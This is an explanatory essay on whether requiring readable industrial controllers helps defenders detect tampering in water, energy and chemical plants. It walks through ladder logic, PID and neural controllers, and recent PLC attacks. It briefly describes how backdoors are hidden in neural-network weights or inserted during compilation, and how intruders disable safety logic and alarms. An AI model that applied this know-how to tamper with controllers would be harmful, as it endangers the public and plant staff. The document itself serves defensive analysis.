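# Does requiring legible controllers help defenders detect tampering in critical infrastructure?

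## How industrial controllers work and where they can be tampered with

Industrial controllers are the devices and programs that run physical equipment in water plants, power grids, refineries and factories. A controller reads sensors, works out a response and adjusts pumps, valves, breakers or other equipment, usually with no person involved. Most controllers follow logic that a trained engineer can read, either written conditions and actions or a short formula with a few tuned numbers. Since at least 2022, a few plants have also used controllers for valves and chemical dosing whose behaviour is learned from data and stored as long lists of numbers.

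A legibility mandate would be a law, standard or purchasing rule that requires readable controllers for some uses. One reason to want such a rule is security, since tampering might be easier to find in logic that people can read. Tampering means an unauthorised change to a controller, its training data, its inputs or what its operators see. Whether legibility makes tampering easier to find depends partly on what a controller consists of and how many of its parts an intruder could alter.

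### One loop through a water tank

*Process Mining of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2019) describes a simulated 100-gallon tank with sensors at the 10, 50 and 90 marks, each detecting only whether liquid is present at its height. If a pump replaced the paper's on/off valve on the inlet, the tank would have nearly everything a control loop needs.

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the general pattern in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology (computers that run physical equipment). A sensor measures a value and sends it to the controller. The controller compares it with a set point, the target value, and sends a command to an actuator, here the pump. The pump changes the water level, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. In most plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer built for this job.

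Staff monitor the loop on an operator display, which for the tank would show the level and whether the pump is on. Operators and engineers also use the display to change set points and adjust the controller's parameters. Unless somebody walks out to look at the tank, staff know only what the display shows about it.

A safety system is a separate controller with its own sensors and actuators. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the tank, it could be a float switch at 95 gallons that cuts power to the pump regardless of what the PLC commands. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept safety systems physically and logically separate from the other controls, but that some modern designs let the two communicate.

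### Three controllers for the same tank

A rule-based controller is a set of explicit conditions and actions. Engineers most often write one in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles the wiring diagrams of old relay panels. Each line, or rung, runs from conditions on the left to an action on the right. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-GraphPLC*, give the reading rules: conditions in series mean AND, parallel branches mean OR. One rung is enough for the tank:

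*If the water is below the 10-gallon mark or the pump is already running, and the water has not reached the 90-gallon mark, run the pump.*

Written as logic, with "low" and "high" true when the sensor at that mark is wet, the rung is

pump = (NOT low OR pump) AND NOT high

At 8 gallons the low sensor is dry, so the pump starts. At 50 gallons the low sensor is wet, but the pump is already running, so it stays on. At 90 gallons it stops, and it stays off while the tank drains back past 50. The same level can therefore give two results, depending on whether the tank is filling or emptying. The logic is all visible in the rung, but a reader has to trace it through several passes to see this behavior. In each pass, called a scan cycle, the PLC reads all inputs, runs the program from the first rung to the last, writes the outputs and handles communications. The cycle typically repeats every 1 to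 100 milliseconds, according to Dantas and colleagues.

Switching a pump fully on and off is crude. A classical feedback controller holds the level steady instead, and needs a sensor that gives the actual level. The standard form is PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. *Interpretable PID Parameter Tuning for Control Engineering using General Dynamic Neural Networks* (2019) puts most deployed controllers in this class, and a PLC can run the formula alongside its rungs:

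pump speed = P × e + I × S + D × (e − e′)

Here e is the error (the set point minus the measured level), S is the sum of all errors so far, and e′ is the error at the previous reading. P, I and D are the gains, fixed numbers that an engineer tunes for the particular tank.

Suppose the set point is 60 gallons, the level is 50, the errors so far add up to 150, and the last error was 11. With gains of 4, 0.1 and 5, the proportional term gives 4 × 10 = 40, in proportion to the current shortfall. The integral term gives 0.1 × 150 = 15. It keeps the pump running when the level reaches 60, where the proportional term falls to zero but water is still flowing out. The derivative term gives 5 × (10 − 11) = −5, which slows the pump because the gap is already closing. The three terms add up to 50, so the pump runs at 50% of full speed. Anyone can redo this sum by hand, but whether 4 is a sensible value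 for P depends on the size of the tank and the strength of the pump, which the formula doesn't show.

A neural controller replaces the formula with a neural network. A small one might have three inputs (level, set point and S) and sixteen internal units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own three weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. To get the pump speed, the network multiplies the sixteen outputs by sixteen more weights and adds up the products and a last constant. The controller has 81 numbers in total. The arithmetic is longer than PID's and no harder, but no single number corresponds to anything an engineer would name.

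Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, built a controller of this type for two real laboratory tanks, one draining into the other. The inputs were the two water levels, the set point and the summed error, and the output was the pump voltage. They trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Over about 400,000 steps, a training program applied the network's voltages to a simulation of the tanks, computed each new level, deducted the square of the remaining error from the score, and adjusted the weights towards whatever scored better. To speed up training, they started from a plain proportional controller and had the network learn corrections to it. On the real tanks, the trained controller tracked its set points even after they opened a drain that the simulation had not included.

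When they trained the network on a single simulated tank, it typically learned to choose its voltages from the set point and levels and to ignore the summed error, S, so it could not have corrected itself on a tank that differed from the simulation. They showed this by feeding the trained network different values of S and plotting its output, which did not change. In a PID controller, the same fault would be visible in the formula as a zero in front of S. Their remedy was to train the network on many simulated tanks with different outlet sizes and pump strengths.

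Zhang and colleagues stress that PID could run this tank well. The case for a neural controller rests on processes such as controlling wastewater acidity, where PID does badly because the response to the same dose varies so much. They studied that kind of process only in simulation.

### From the workstation, or from the data, to the plant

A PLC program starts on an engineering workstation, an ordinary computer with the PLC vendor's software, where an engineer edits a project file containing the program and its settings. *ICSREF* (2018), a paper on analysing compiled PLC programs, describes how the software compiles the program into a binary, the workstation transfers the binary to the PLC (engineers call this a program download), and the runtime, a layer of software on the PLC, loads and executes it. According to *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable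 Logic Controllers* (2022), a workstation can also fetch the program back from the PLC, and separate commands can change values in the PLC's memory.

So the rung above exists in at least two forms. People read the drawing in the project file, while the PLC runs compiled code to control the water.

Learned weights take one of several longer routes. The training program can learn in a simulator, as it did for the laboratory tank. It can also learn to imitate an existing controller. *Neural Network Based Explicit MPC for Chemical Reactor Control* (2019) describes a network trained on the decisions of a controller that needed more computation to run a simulated reactor. The finished network took up less than 7 kB, or fewer than 1,800 numbers at four bytes each, and a small processor could evaluate it in milliseconds. Finally, the training program can learn from the plant's own records. In *Dynamics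 Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more than two years of logs from a filtration pilot at the water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, where 480 sensor channels recorded a value every second. Their software only predicted sensor values, but they describe the goal of such work as a learner that trains on the logs before installation and keeps adapting in the plant.

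In each case the result is a file of weights that somebody copies to a controller or a server on site, along with the software that runs it. If learning continues after installation, the weights drift from the ones engineers tested and stop matching the stored copy, even if nobody has tampered with them.

### Where learned controllers already run

The best-documented case of direct control by a learned controller is at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi chemical plant in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes because conventional controls had not worked. A learned controller has commanded those valves for more than four years, as production technology manager Yoshiro Sakura recounts in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from plant data. For six months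 it only recommended settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. Then, in early 2022, it ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. Sakura says "the AI model was never the only safety barrier"; rule-based limits constrain it, and the old alarms and safety systems remain active.

Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored that coverage, so the reported 40% saving in steam calls for some caution. There is little doubt that the controller commands the valves directly, and plant staff describe the same arrangement in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They also say that during the first weeks operators phoned to ask whether they could switch the controller off, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. This matters for detection because strange valve movements were part of normal operation at this plant.

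Saudi Aramco has a larger deployment. In October 2025, Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reported that several coordinated agents from the same supplier directly control acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant, and that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Both of these use an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming and are not, strictly, neural controllers. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a close relative of the algorithm that uses kernel approximation, which fits a function to data in a different way from a neural network. The difference probably matters little for legibility, since a kernel method also stores behaviour as fitted numbers rather than written conditions.

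In Drayton Valley, a town of about 8,000, software from the startup RL Core adjusts how much treatment chemical the drinking water plant uses and how often it washes its filters, as Hemmadi (2025) reports in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*. The software runs on servers at the plant, and operators set the ranges it can work within. RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* specifies that the software changes dosing set points. That puts it one level above the ENEOS controller, since it makes changes without operator approval but through the plant's existing controls. The town's infrastructure manager, Shelley Terry, describes "fewer surprises in the control room" in a company press release, 01net's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that three water and wastewater plants in Alberta and British Columbia use the company's system.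 The commercial version keeps learning after installation and lets operators take over, according to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*. Hemmadi calls the method reinforcement learning and does not specify a neural network.

Other systems only advise. Hemmadi describes Basetwo, whose software recommends temperatures and pressures to engineers at manufacturers, though the company is working on direct control. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used four years of a water utility's records to train an agent that recommends pump and valve settings for the next 24 hours. Coblin and colleagues cite commercial cooling systems as an established use of reinforcement learning. Smaller models also run on the PLC itself, where they do jobs such as spotting anomalies and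 balancing loads, according to guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber security agencies.

### Where tampering can occur

On the tank, an intruder could alter any of six things.

| Place | On the tank | Which controllers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The rung, the code for the PID formula, or the software that evaluates the network | All |
| Weights | The 81 numbers | Neural |
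| Training data | The logs or simulated tanks behind those numbers | Neural |
| Sensor values | The level reading that reaches the controller | All |
| Settings | The set point of 60, the PID gains, the limits around a learned controller | All |
| Operator display | The level and pump state that staff see | All |

Wherever it applied, a legibility mandate would remove the weights and the training data from this list and make the program readable. It would leave the other three places unchanged. If the level reading sticks at 50 gallons while the tank fills, the controller keeps pumping whether it runs a correct PID formula or a correct neural network. An engineer who reads the formula will find nothing wrong with it, and only the separate float switch can prevent an overflow. An attacker can likewise change a set point without changing any rung of the program.

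Readable logic also runs on software that plant engineers do not normally read. *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security, lists the runtime, the PLC's network module and the control program among the components open to attack. The safety system is also a controller, with its own program, settings and sensors, so it is exposed to attack in the same ways.

Intruders have done damage without neural networks. Several US agencies described disruptions in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) in which intruders interfered with project files and manipulated the data on operator displays.

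## What "legible" and "detect" mean, and the argument for a mandate

The project files mentioned in the FBI advisory contain ladder logic, which PLC engineers read every day. How much that helps defenders depends on what else "readable" includes and how much of the detection a person can do by reading.

### Four kinds of readability

People who call a controller readable may mean any of four things:

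- An engineer can read the notation.
- The program is short enough to follow.
- The text matches what runs.
- A reader can predict the behaviour from the text.

Machine learning researchers have terms for notation and length. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in reasonable time. A third term, algorithmic transparency, refers to how well people understand the training procedure, so it doesn't apply to logic that an engineer wrote by hand. Lipton was mainly discussing models that make single predictions, which is probably why he leaves out two things that matter a great deal for a controller: whether the logic people read matches the running code, and how the system behaves over time.

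A decision tree can set a chemical dose through a series of plain yes/no questions about the sensor readings, such as "is the flow above 40 litres a second?" Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds the dose. If the tree has 10,000 leaves and is evenly balanced, no decision takes more than 14 questions. An engineer could trace one decision in a minute, but tracing all 10,000 paths at that rate would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

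Lipton noticed this gap between the size of a tree and the effort of following one path, and concluded that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists could be "less transparent than comparatively compact neural networks". The tank's 81-number network is compact next to this tree. The gap makes the tree much more useful for detecting tampering after an incident than before one. An investigator with the sensor records can follow the path the controller took and judge the dose at the end of it. Anyone looking for a harmful leaf that the controller has never used may have to read every leaf.

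A mandate would therefore need a size limit, and there is no agreed way to set one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes capping the depth of its trees because there is a limit to how much people can trace. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) tested people more directly, with multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output and how it would behave as one variable changed. A regulator could test engineers on control programs in the same way.

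The PID formula is short and easy to read. Predicting the tank's level over the next hour is harder than calculating the next pump speed, because each speed changes the level, which then feeds back into the formula.

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, show how much the two can differ. They trained neural controllers on two simulated tasks, holding a pendulum upright and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They then derived short algebraic formulas and much smaller networks from these controllers, and tuned them until their average scores were comparable. Compared with the original controllers, the formulas had significantly more situations in which the system went badly wrong and stayed wrong for a long time, sometimes forever. Average scores did not reveal these cases, which Cyranka and colleagues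 confirmed by computer-assisted proof.

The result shows that someone can read every symbol of a controller and still not know what it will do. It is not a reason to distrust PID, because the formulas came from an automated search, whereas an engineer tuning a PID loop can draw on decades of control theory.

A ladder program has a different weakness, since its project file cannot prove that the compiled binary on the PLC matches it. Neural controllers also have this gap. *ImpNet* (2022) demonstrated a backdoor inserted into a network during compilation, so a controller can be compromised even if its weights are clean.

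A legible controller is one whose deployed logic or formula a trained engineer can read and follow. The 10,000-leaf tree is not legible, because nobody can follow all of it. The PID formula is legible if the controller uses the gains written on the page, and the ladder program is legible if somebody has established that the binary matches it. The definition does not require predictable behaviour, which would exclude most feedback controllers because their behaviour depends on the plant as much as on the formula.

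### Explainable, transparent and verified controllers

A rule could easily ask for something close to legibility and get much less help with tampering.

An explainable controller comes with an account of its decisions, often produced afterwards by separate software. Lipton distinguishes these accounts from transparency because they often do not show how a model works. An investigator who suspects tampering would have to trust the explanation software as well as the controller.

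"Transparent" has at least two meanings. Lipton uses it to mean that people can understand how a system works. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which NIST is now revising, it means how much information about a system, including its training data and deployment decisions, reaches the people who deal with it. By NIST's definition, a supplier who hands over a neural controller's weights, training records and test results is more transparent than one who locks a simple ladder program behind a password, even though no engineer can understand the weights.

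A formally verified controller has a mathematical proof that it meets a stated requirement. The tank's rung is small enough to verify on paper. It depends on three true-or-false values (low, high and whether the pump is already running), so there are eight cases to check. In the four cases where the water has reached the 90-gallon mark, the rung turns the pump off, so the requirement "never pump above 90 gallons" holds, provided the sensor works.

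A proof like this does not require a human-readable program. For example, Cyranka and colleagues proved that a system run by a deep neural controller can enter an endless cycle. Verification can also expose tampering without an older copy to compare, because an altered program may fail the proof, but only if someone has already written down the right requirement.

### Five stages of detection

Suppose an intruder deletes the condition that stops the pump when the tank is 90% full. The rung changes from

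pump = (NOT low OR pump) AND NOT high

to

pump = NOT low OR pump

Once the pump starts, nothing in the program stops it. On an identical tank run by the neural controller, the intruder changes some of the 81 weights, and that pump also keeps running past 90 gallons.

Detecting tampering can mean noticing that something is wrong. If the intruder alters the rung while the tank is draining with the pump off, the tank behaves as before until the level falls below 10 gallons and climbs back past 90. Then the float switch cuts the power at 95, or the tank overflows. Before then, legible logic gives no warning unless somebody happens to read it.

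Engineers usually *confirm a change* with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which produces a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. An engineer hashes the controller's file and a known-good copy, and if the fingerprints differ, so do the files. This works equally well for programs and weights, so legibility doesn't help confirm a change.

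According to Instrumentation Tools' *#5 PLC Best Practices*, PLC processors generally lack the capacity to compute hashes while running, and trying might crash them. *#5 PLC Best Practices* suggests having the engineering workstation or operator display calculate the hashes instead, perhaps once a day. Some PLCs offer only a checksum, a simpler fingerprint. Authorised changes also alter the hash or checksum, so the method is awkward for a controller that keeps learning after installation.

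A hash shows only that the two files differ. To find out where, the engineer compares them line by line. The program is missing one condition, while perhaps nine of the network's 81 numbers are different, or all of them if the intruder retrained it.

*Establishing what the change does.* Comparing the programs is almost enough to show the effect, because the missing condition is the one that stopped the pump at the high mark. A list of nine altered weights doesn't show the effect, but the engineer can find it by running both networks and comparing the pump speeds. Three inputs with 100 values each give a million cases, which a laptop can run in seconds, and a plot would show the altered network still pumping above 90 gallons.

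This approach becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. For a controller that read all 480 sensor channels of the Drayton Valley pilot, testing every combination of just two values per channel would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ runs. Investigators could replay the recorded sensor values instead. They would learn what the altered network did in those conditions, but not what it would do in others.

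*Showing that the restored version is clean.* If engineers have a known-good copy, they reinstall it and compare fingerprints again, whichever kind of controller it is. This is harder when nobody is sure that the stored copy predates the tampering. In their July 2026 update, the FBI and its partner agencies tell plants to check backups for malicious logic before restoring them. Engineers can check the tank's program by reading one rung.

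Defenders have no comparable check for stored weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. It states that after an attempted repair, defenders "cannot be certain that the model is completely clean".

So legibility contributes most when investigators want to know what a change does, and when they have no copy that they trust.

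### The stages in a NIST exercise

Real investigations are more complicated than this. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft NIST guide (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), works through a simulated attack on a small production line that runs unattended from 5 am to 9 pm. An intruder kept changing the setting that selects which product to make, so the line rejected the parts the operator had loaded and dropped them on the floor. Every value the intruder chose was valid, and the program never changed.

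On the first day, the operator reported the mess as a mistake. On the second, camera footage showed the operator touching the display shortly before the unattended run, and management wrongly wrote the operator up for repeated errors. On the third, an engineer read the control logic and worked out that only the operator display and the engineering workstation could change the setting. The engineer then added the setting to the plant's data records, which showed changes while nobody was on shift. On the fifth day, an alarm on connections to the PLC detected the intruder in the act, and recordings of activity on the workstation matched the logged changes.

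Hashing the program on any of those five days would have shown no difference. The logic contained nothing harmful, but reading it helped narrow down where the change could have come from. The team still had to rule out a change to the program, so they reset the PLC, reinstalled the known-good copy and compared checksums, which meant planning an outage of about four hours.

PLC security specialists have also treated readability more as a help to investigators than as a defence. *Secure PLC Coding Practices*, a list of 20 recommendations, came out of a volunteer project with more than 900 registered users. Fluchs (2021), in *Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices Available Now*, explains that the project left out useful suggestions if their only security benefit was more readable code, which she equates with easier incident response. Twelve of the 20 recommendations protect the integrity of logic,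 variables or input and output values. But the project was choosing between ways of writing PLC code, which is readable to begin with, so its judgement is only weak evidence on whether to allow neural controllers.

### The argument in five premises

Put as strongly as possible, the security case for a legibility mandate needs five premises:

1. Tampering lies in the controller's logic.
2. Defenders read what actually runs.
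3. A trained reader recognises harmful logic.
4. Tampering is harder to find in neural controllers.
5. All this holds as attackers improve.

If all five are true, requiring legible controllers makes tampering easier to detect, and will continue to. The mandate could still be worthwhile if each is true often enough, though not in every case, but it is easy to overestimate how often that is.

The exercise that Powell and colleagues describe is a counterexample to premise 1, since all the harm came from a setting. The FBI advisory describes a case that fits the premise. At one US victim, the intruders' project file kept the existing ladder logic and added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. A mandate can help a reader find that kind of change, but not false sensor readings or a false operator display.

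Premise 2 requires the text to match the running code and somebody to check it. The agencies recommend that plants use the vendor's integrity tools and also visually compare the running program with known-good logic. That comparison takes time, staff and the right software. In the NIST exercise, the forensics team had taken away the laptop with the PLC vendor's software, so the engineer had to have the licence transferred to a new workstation before anyone could check the program, even though it was readable.

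Premise 3 is easy to accept for the tank, where one short rung has lost an obvious condition, but harder to accept for a long program. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) argues that a person cannot work out the decision by thought when there are too many rules, even if each rule is simple. Defenders also need to know the plant, since nobody can tell from the formula alone whether raising a PID gain from 4 to 40 is dangerous.

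Reading catches tampering only when all three premises hold, so their rates multiply. Suppose half of all tampering is in the logic, defenders read the running version in 80% of those cases, and they spot the harm in 60% of the cases they read. Reading would then find 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24, or about a quarter of all tampering. These figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. A hash comparison would have caught some of that quarter anyway, so the mandate would add less than that.

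The whole argument depends on the comparison in premise 4, which researchers who build backdoors have asserted themselves. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) hid backdoors in neural agents that play simulated two-player games. They assume that a user can recognise a malicious agent from oddities in how its program is built, but "cannot find a backdoor hidden in the parameters of a neural network". They also describe writing the same behaviour as an ordinary program, and dismiss this as impractical for an attacker because it would be "easily detectable due to the explicit branch".

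This testimony is useful because it comes from people thinking as attackers and compares one behaviour in two forms. But Wang and colleagues assumed that the user would find the branch, and did not test this by giving the program to engineers. They also had in mind a program that made no attempt to disguise the branch, and a careful attacker might make it less conspicuous.

Other researchers are less absolute about the difficulty of detecting tampering in neural networks. *NeuronInspect* (2019) attributes the difficulty of detecting backdoors partly to models' lack of transparency and partly to defenders not knowing the trigger or its target, but it also presents a detection method. Microsoft's February 2026 overview of backdoors in language models notes that a model consists of both code and weights, and that either can be tampered with. A neural controller is therefore partly readable,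 since defenders can inspect its code as they would any other program.

The tank example suggests that premise 4 is too broad. Investigators who have a known-good copy can confirm a change to weights as easily as a change to a program. Weights are harder to check when investigators need to know what the change does, or when the tampering happened before anyone stored a copy, for instance during training.

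Premise 5 matters because plants often keep a PLC for decades, so a rule adopted now would have to work against attackers in the 2040s. If those attackers learn to write harmful logic that looks ordinary, a trained reader will recognise less of it. Defenders may also find better ways to inspect weights, which would reduce the advantage of legible controllers even if reading ladder logic remained just as effective.

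## What investigators found in attacks on rule-based controllers

Premise 1 is that tampering occurs in the controller's logic, and reports on real attacks are the best available test of it. The attacks below all hit conventional industrial controls, so they show how much readable logic has helped in practice. None of the reports mentions a neural controller, so they can't show how investigators would have coped with one.

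### Overridden safety logic in the United States

The strongest support for the premise is the advisory on Iranian-affiliated intruders that the FBI and partner agencies published in April 2026 and updated on 22 July. The group had been disrupting PLCs since at least March at government facilities, water and wastewater systems, and energy companies. A few victims suffered operational disruption and lost money.

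In the April version, the FBI and its partners reported that intruders had copied project files off the PLCs, which may help them prepare later changes, and had manipulated the data on operator displays. The agencies also mentioned "malicious interactions" with project files without explaining them. By July they specified that intruders had modified and deleted logic in the project files. These changes had switched off important shutdowns and alarms, so equipment could become unsafe without warning to staff.

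The agencies don't explain why three and a half months passed between the two accounts. Intruders may have started altering logic only after April, investigators may have needed that long to find the changes, or the agencies may have known about the changes and withheld the details. Only the second explanation would be evidence against legibility, because federal investigators would have been slow to find changes in a language that PLC engineers read every day.

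The most detailed finding is that one victim's altered project file kept the ordinary logic but overrode the safe limits. On the example tank, the pump would still start at 10 gallons and fill the tank as usual, but it would no longer stop at 90. Staff would see nothing unusual until the water passed 90 gallons. If the intruders had also disabled the alarm, staff would get no alert at that point, and a manipulated display might still show a safe level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a more worrying example, in which an operator does not detect dangerous levels of chemicals.

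The agencies do not say whether the intruders made all of these changes at any one plant. The disabled shutdown logic seems to have been part of the PLC's own project file. If so, a separate safety system, like the float switch on the tank, would have kept working unless the intruders had reached it too.

Reading the program clearly helped in this case. The agencies credit the finding to analysis of the project file, and they could identify which logic the intruders had kept, which they had added and what the overridden instructions were for. Legibility should help most with establishing what a change did. With a neural controller, the agencies would have had to infer the purpose of the change from the network's outputs.

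The agencies have not said how anyone first noticed the disruptions. They identified them by working with the victims, which suggests that at least some victims knew something was wrong before anyone examined a program. The agencies also do not say how long the analysis took, or whether investigators had a clean copy of the program to compare with the altered one.

A later analysis, Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), covers a sustained campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the US and the UK. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked with Siemens, a PLC maker whose products the intruders in the FBI advisory targeted. Unit 42 attributes the campaign to CyberAv3ngers, a group that the US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The group began by defacing operator displays,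 which anyone can notice, and moved on to manipulating safety controls. If other attackers follow the same path, premise 1 will fit future attacks better than past ones.

### How the agencies tell plants to look for altered logic

The July update recommends using the vendor's integrity tools and visually comparing the logic with a known-good version. An integrity tool can confirm that a program has changed without anyone understanding the program. The visual comparison is for finding out what changed, and only this check needs readable logic.

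Intruders had altered some reusable code modules, so the agencies added guidance on such modules. Rockwell Automation, a large PLC maker, calls them Add-On Instructions, and other makers call them function blocks. An engineer writes and names a piece of logic once and can use it anywhere in the program as a single box on a rung.

Suppose a utility has 40 tanks and one module that decides when a tank is full. The program has 40 rungs, each showing a box with the module's name. If somebody changes the limit inside the module, the change affects all 40 tanks, but the rungs look the same. An engineer who compares only the rungs will conclude that the program has not been tampered with, but could check the limit for all 40 tanks by opening the module and reading it once.

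The agencies also want plants to validate the input and output configuration, which links the names in a program to physical sensors and equipment. The tank's rung works only if "high" refers to the sensor at the 90-gallon mark, and the rung doesn't show whether it does.

Deleted logic is harder to detect by reading than added logic. An engineer reading an unfamiliar program may well notice a rung that overrides a safety limit, because it looks odd. A deleted alarm leaves nothing odd to notice, so the engineer needs a known-good copy of the program or a separate list of the alarms the plant should have.

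This makes the known-good copy very important, and the agencies warn plants not to assume it is clean. If a plant made its latest backup after the intruders had changed the program, comparing the backup with the running program, by tool or by eye, will find nothing. An engineer can still read the program and judge whether it makes sense for the plant. This is probably the advisory's best argument for legibility, although reading is better at catching added logic than deleted logic.

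Plants can also make tampering harder. Some PLCs have a physical switch that prevents remote changes to the program, and the agencies recommend leaving it in that position. In July they added that engineers should validate the project file before turning the switch, because turning it locks in whatever program the PLC has. The switch protects any program, readable or not, but a readable program is easier to check beforehand.

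CISA's (2026) press release on the update lists four new or revised measures. Three would apply in the same way to a neural controller: following the manufacturer's security guidance, controlling network access to PLCs, and warning service providers about the threat. Legibility matters only to part of the fourth, checking project files for unauthorised changes. The agencies give no figures on how well any of these measures work, including how many plants checked their project files, how many found changes, or how many changes they missed.

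### Replaced programs in 2023, locked-out operators in 2026

An earlier CyberAv3ngers campaign was much easier to notice. Starting in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 PLCs at US sites, all made by the Israeli company Unitronics and equipped with an operator display. According to CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), the intruders left an image that began "You have been hacked".

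Staff could tell from the image that somebody had been in the device, but not that anybody had changed the program. In a later update, the FBI and its partners reported that the intruders had also replaced the ladder logic with their own and renamed devices, probably to keep the owners from regaining access. Wholesale replacement is among the easiest changes for an engineer to recognise, because the plant's own logic is gone, but a hash check would detect it just as well.

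Even so, the agencies wrote in July 2026 that this malicious code "continues to be observed to date", more than two and a half years after the campaign began. They don't make clear whether some plants still run programs from 2023 or whether the group has kept installing them. If some plants do still run the 2023 programs, legibility hasn't helped them, because nobody there has looked at the readable program or acted on the unmistakable sign of intrusion and repeated public warnings.

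A different kind of attack began four days after the agencies updated their advisory. On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Vicens's *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'* (2026). Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks target water systems in multiple states* (2026) also reports attacks on nine systems in Michigan. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

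The reported harm in these attacks came from locking operators out. The intruders changed passwords and network addresses on the PLCs, so staff could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Victims reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. In its own alert that day, CISA (2026) linked the attacks to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. State officials nevertheless said the attacks had not compromised drinking water quality, according to Municipal Sewer & Water.

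Staff could tell that they had lost contact with their equipment without reading a program. Reading one would not have helped, because passwords and addresses are settings, not part of the program. A lockout can also stop engineers from reading the program, because they can't retrieve it from a PLC they can't log in to. CISA advised keeping a clean backup for this situation.

How badly an attack affected a utility depended on other things. The FBI and EPA list the PLC's model, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, what that equipment did, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. Many utilities could make that switch. American University's *How hackers attack municipal water systems and why utilities are vulnerable* describes utilities shutting down the control computers and sending people out to work the equipment by hand.

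By contrast, one victim in the FBI and EPA notice reported modified project files after seeing discrepancies in the ladder logic across several sites. The agencies describe the case in only one sentence, but theirs is the only published account here in which the program itself was the first sign of tampering.

That sentence could mean that each site's program differed from its stored copy, or that programs which should have resembled one another did not. In the second case, each site's program served as a reference for checking the others, which would help a utility without a trustworthy backup. Programs for similar pumping stations often don't match exactly, because each station has its own limits and equipment names, so their hashes would differ even without tampering. An engineer can look past those differences and see that one station has a rung that the others lack.

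Investigators could compare neural controllers this way only if every station ran an identical copy of the network, in which case comparing hashes would be enough. If engineers had trained each network on its own station's data, the weights would differ even without tampering, so comparing the files would reveal nothing.

Much about the July attacks remains unknown. The FBI and EPA notice does not explain what the modified project files did, or whether the victim found them before or after a lockout. Other utilities may have had altered logic without knowing it, because restoring a backup after a lockout overwrites the program that would have shown the change. In August the US government had still not attributed the attacks to anyone, according to American University. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a memo to the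 water industry that mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence of its involvement in Minnesota.

### Attacks on settings, commands and firmware

In 2024, US agencies drafted an advisory about pro-Russian hackers who had broken into several water facilities. According to the draft, quoted in KTVZ's *US officials find weak security practices at water plants*, the hackers in each case "maxed out set points, altered other settings, turned off alarm mechanisms" and changed passwords to lock operators out. The facilities suffered limited physical disruption. They quickly disconnected their industrial computers from the public internet and resumed normal operation.

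Maxing out the tank's set point would mean raising it from 60 gallons to 100. The PID formula would still work as designed, filling the tank to the brim. An engineer who read the formula would find nothing wrong, but an operator who saw "100" on the display would probably notice the change at once. The neural controller for the same tank also takes the set point as an input, so an operator would be at least as likely to notice the change with that controller.

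These hackers turned alarms off, while the intruders in the FBI advisory disabled alarm logic in the program. Staff get no warning in either case, but requiring readable programs would help investigators only in the second, where the intruders changed the program.

In January 2024, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. Dragos, an industrial security firm, published an analysis that July and named the malware FrostyGoop. The attackers sent commands to the heating controllers, which then reported inaccurate measurements, causing the system to malfunction. They also replaced the controllers' firmware, or built-in software, with an older version that the company could not monitor.

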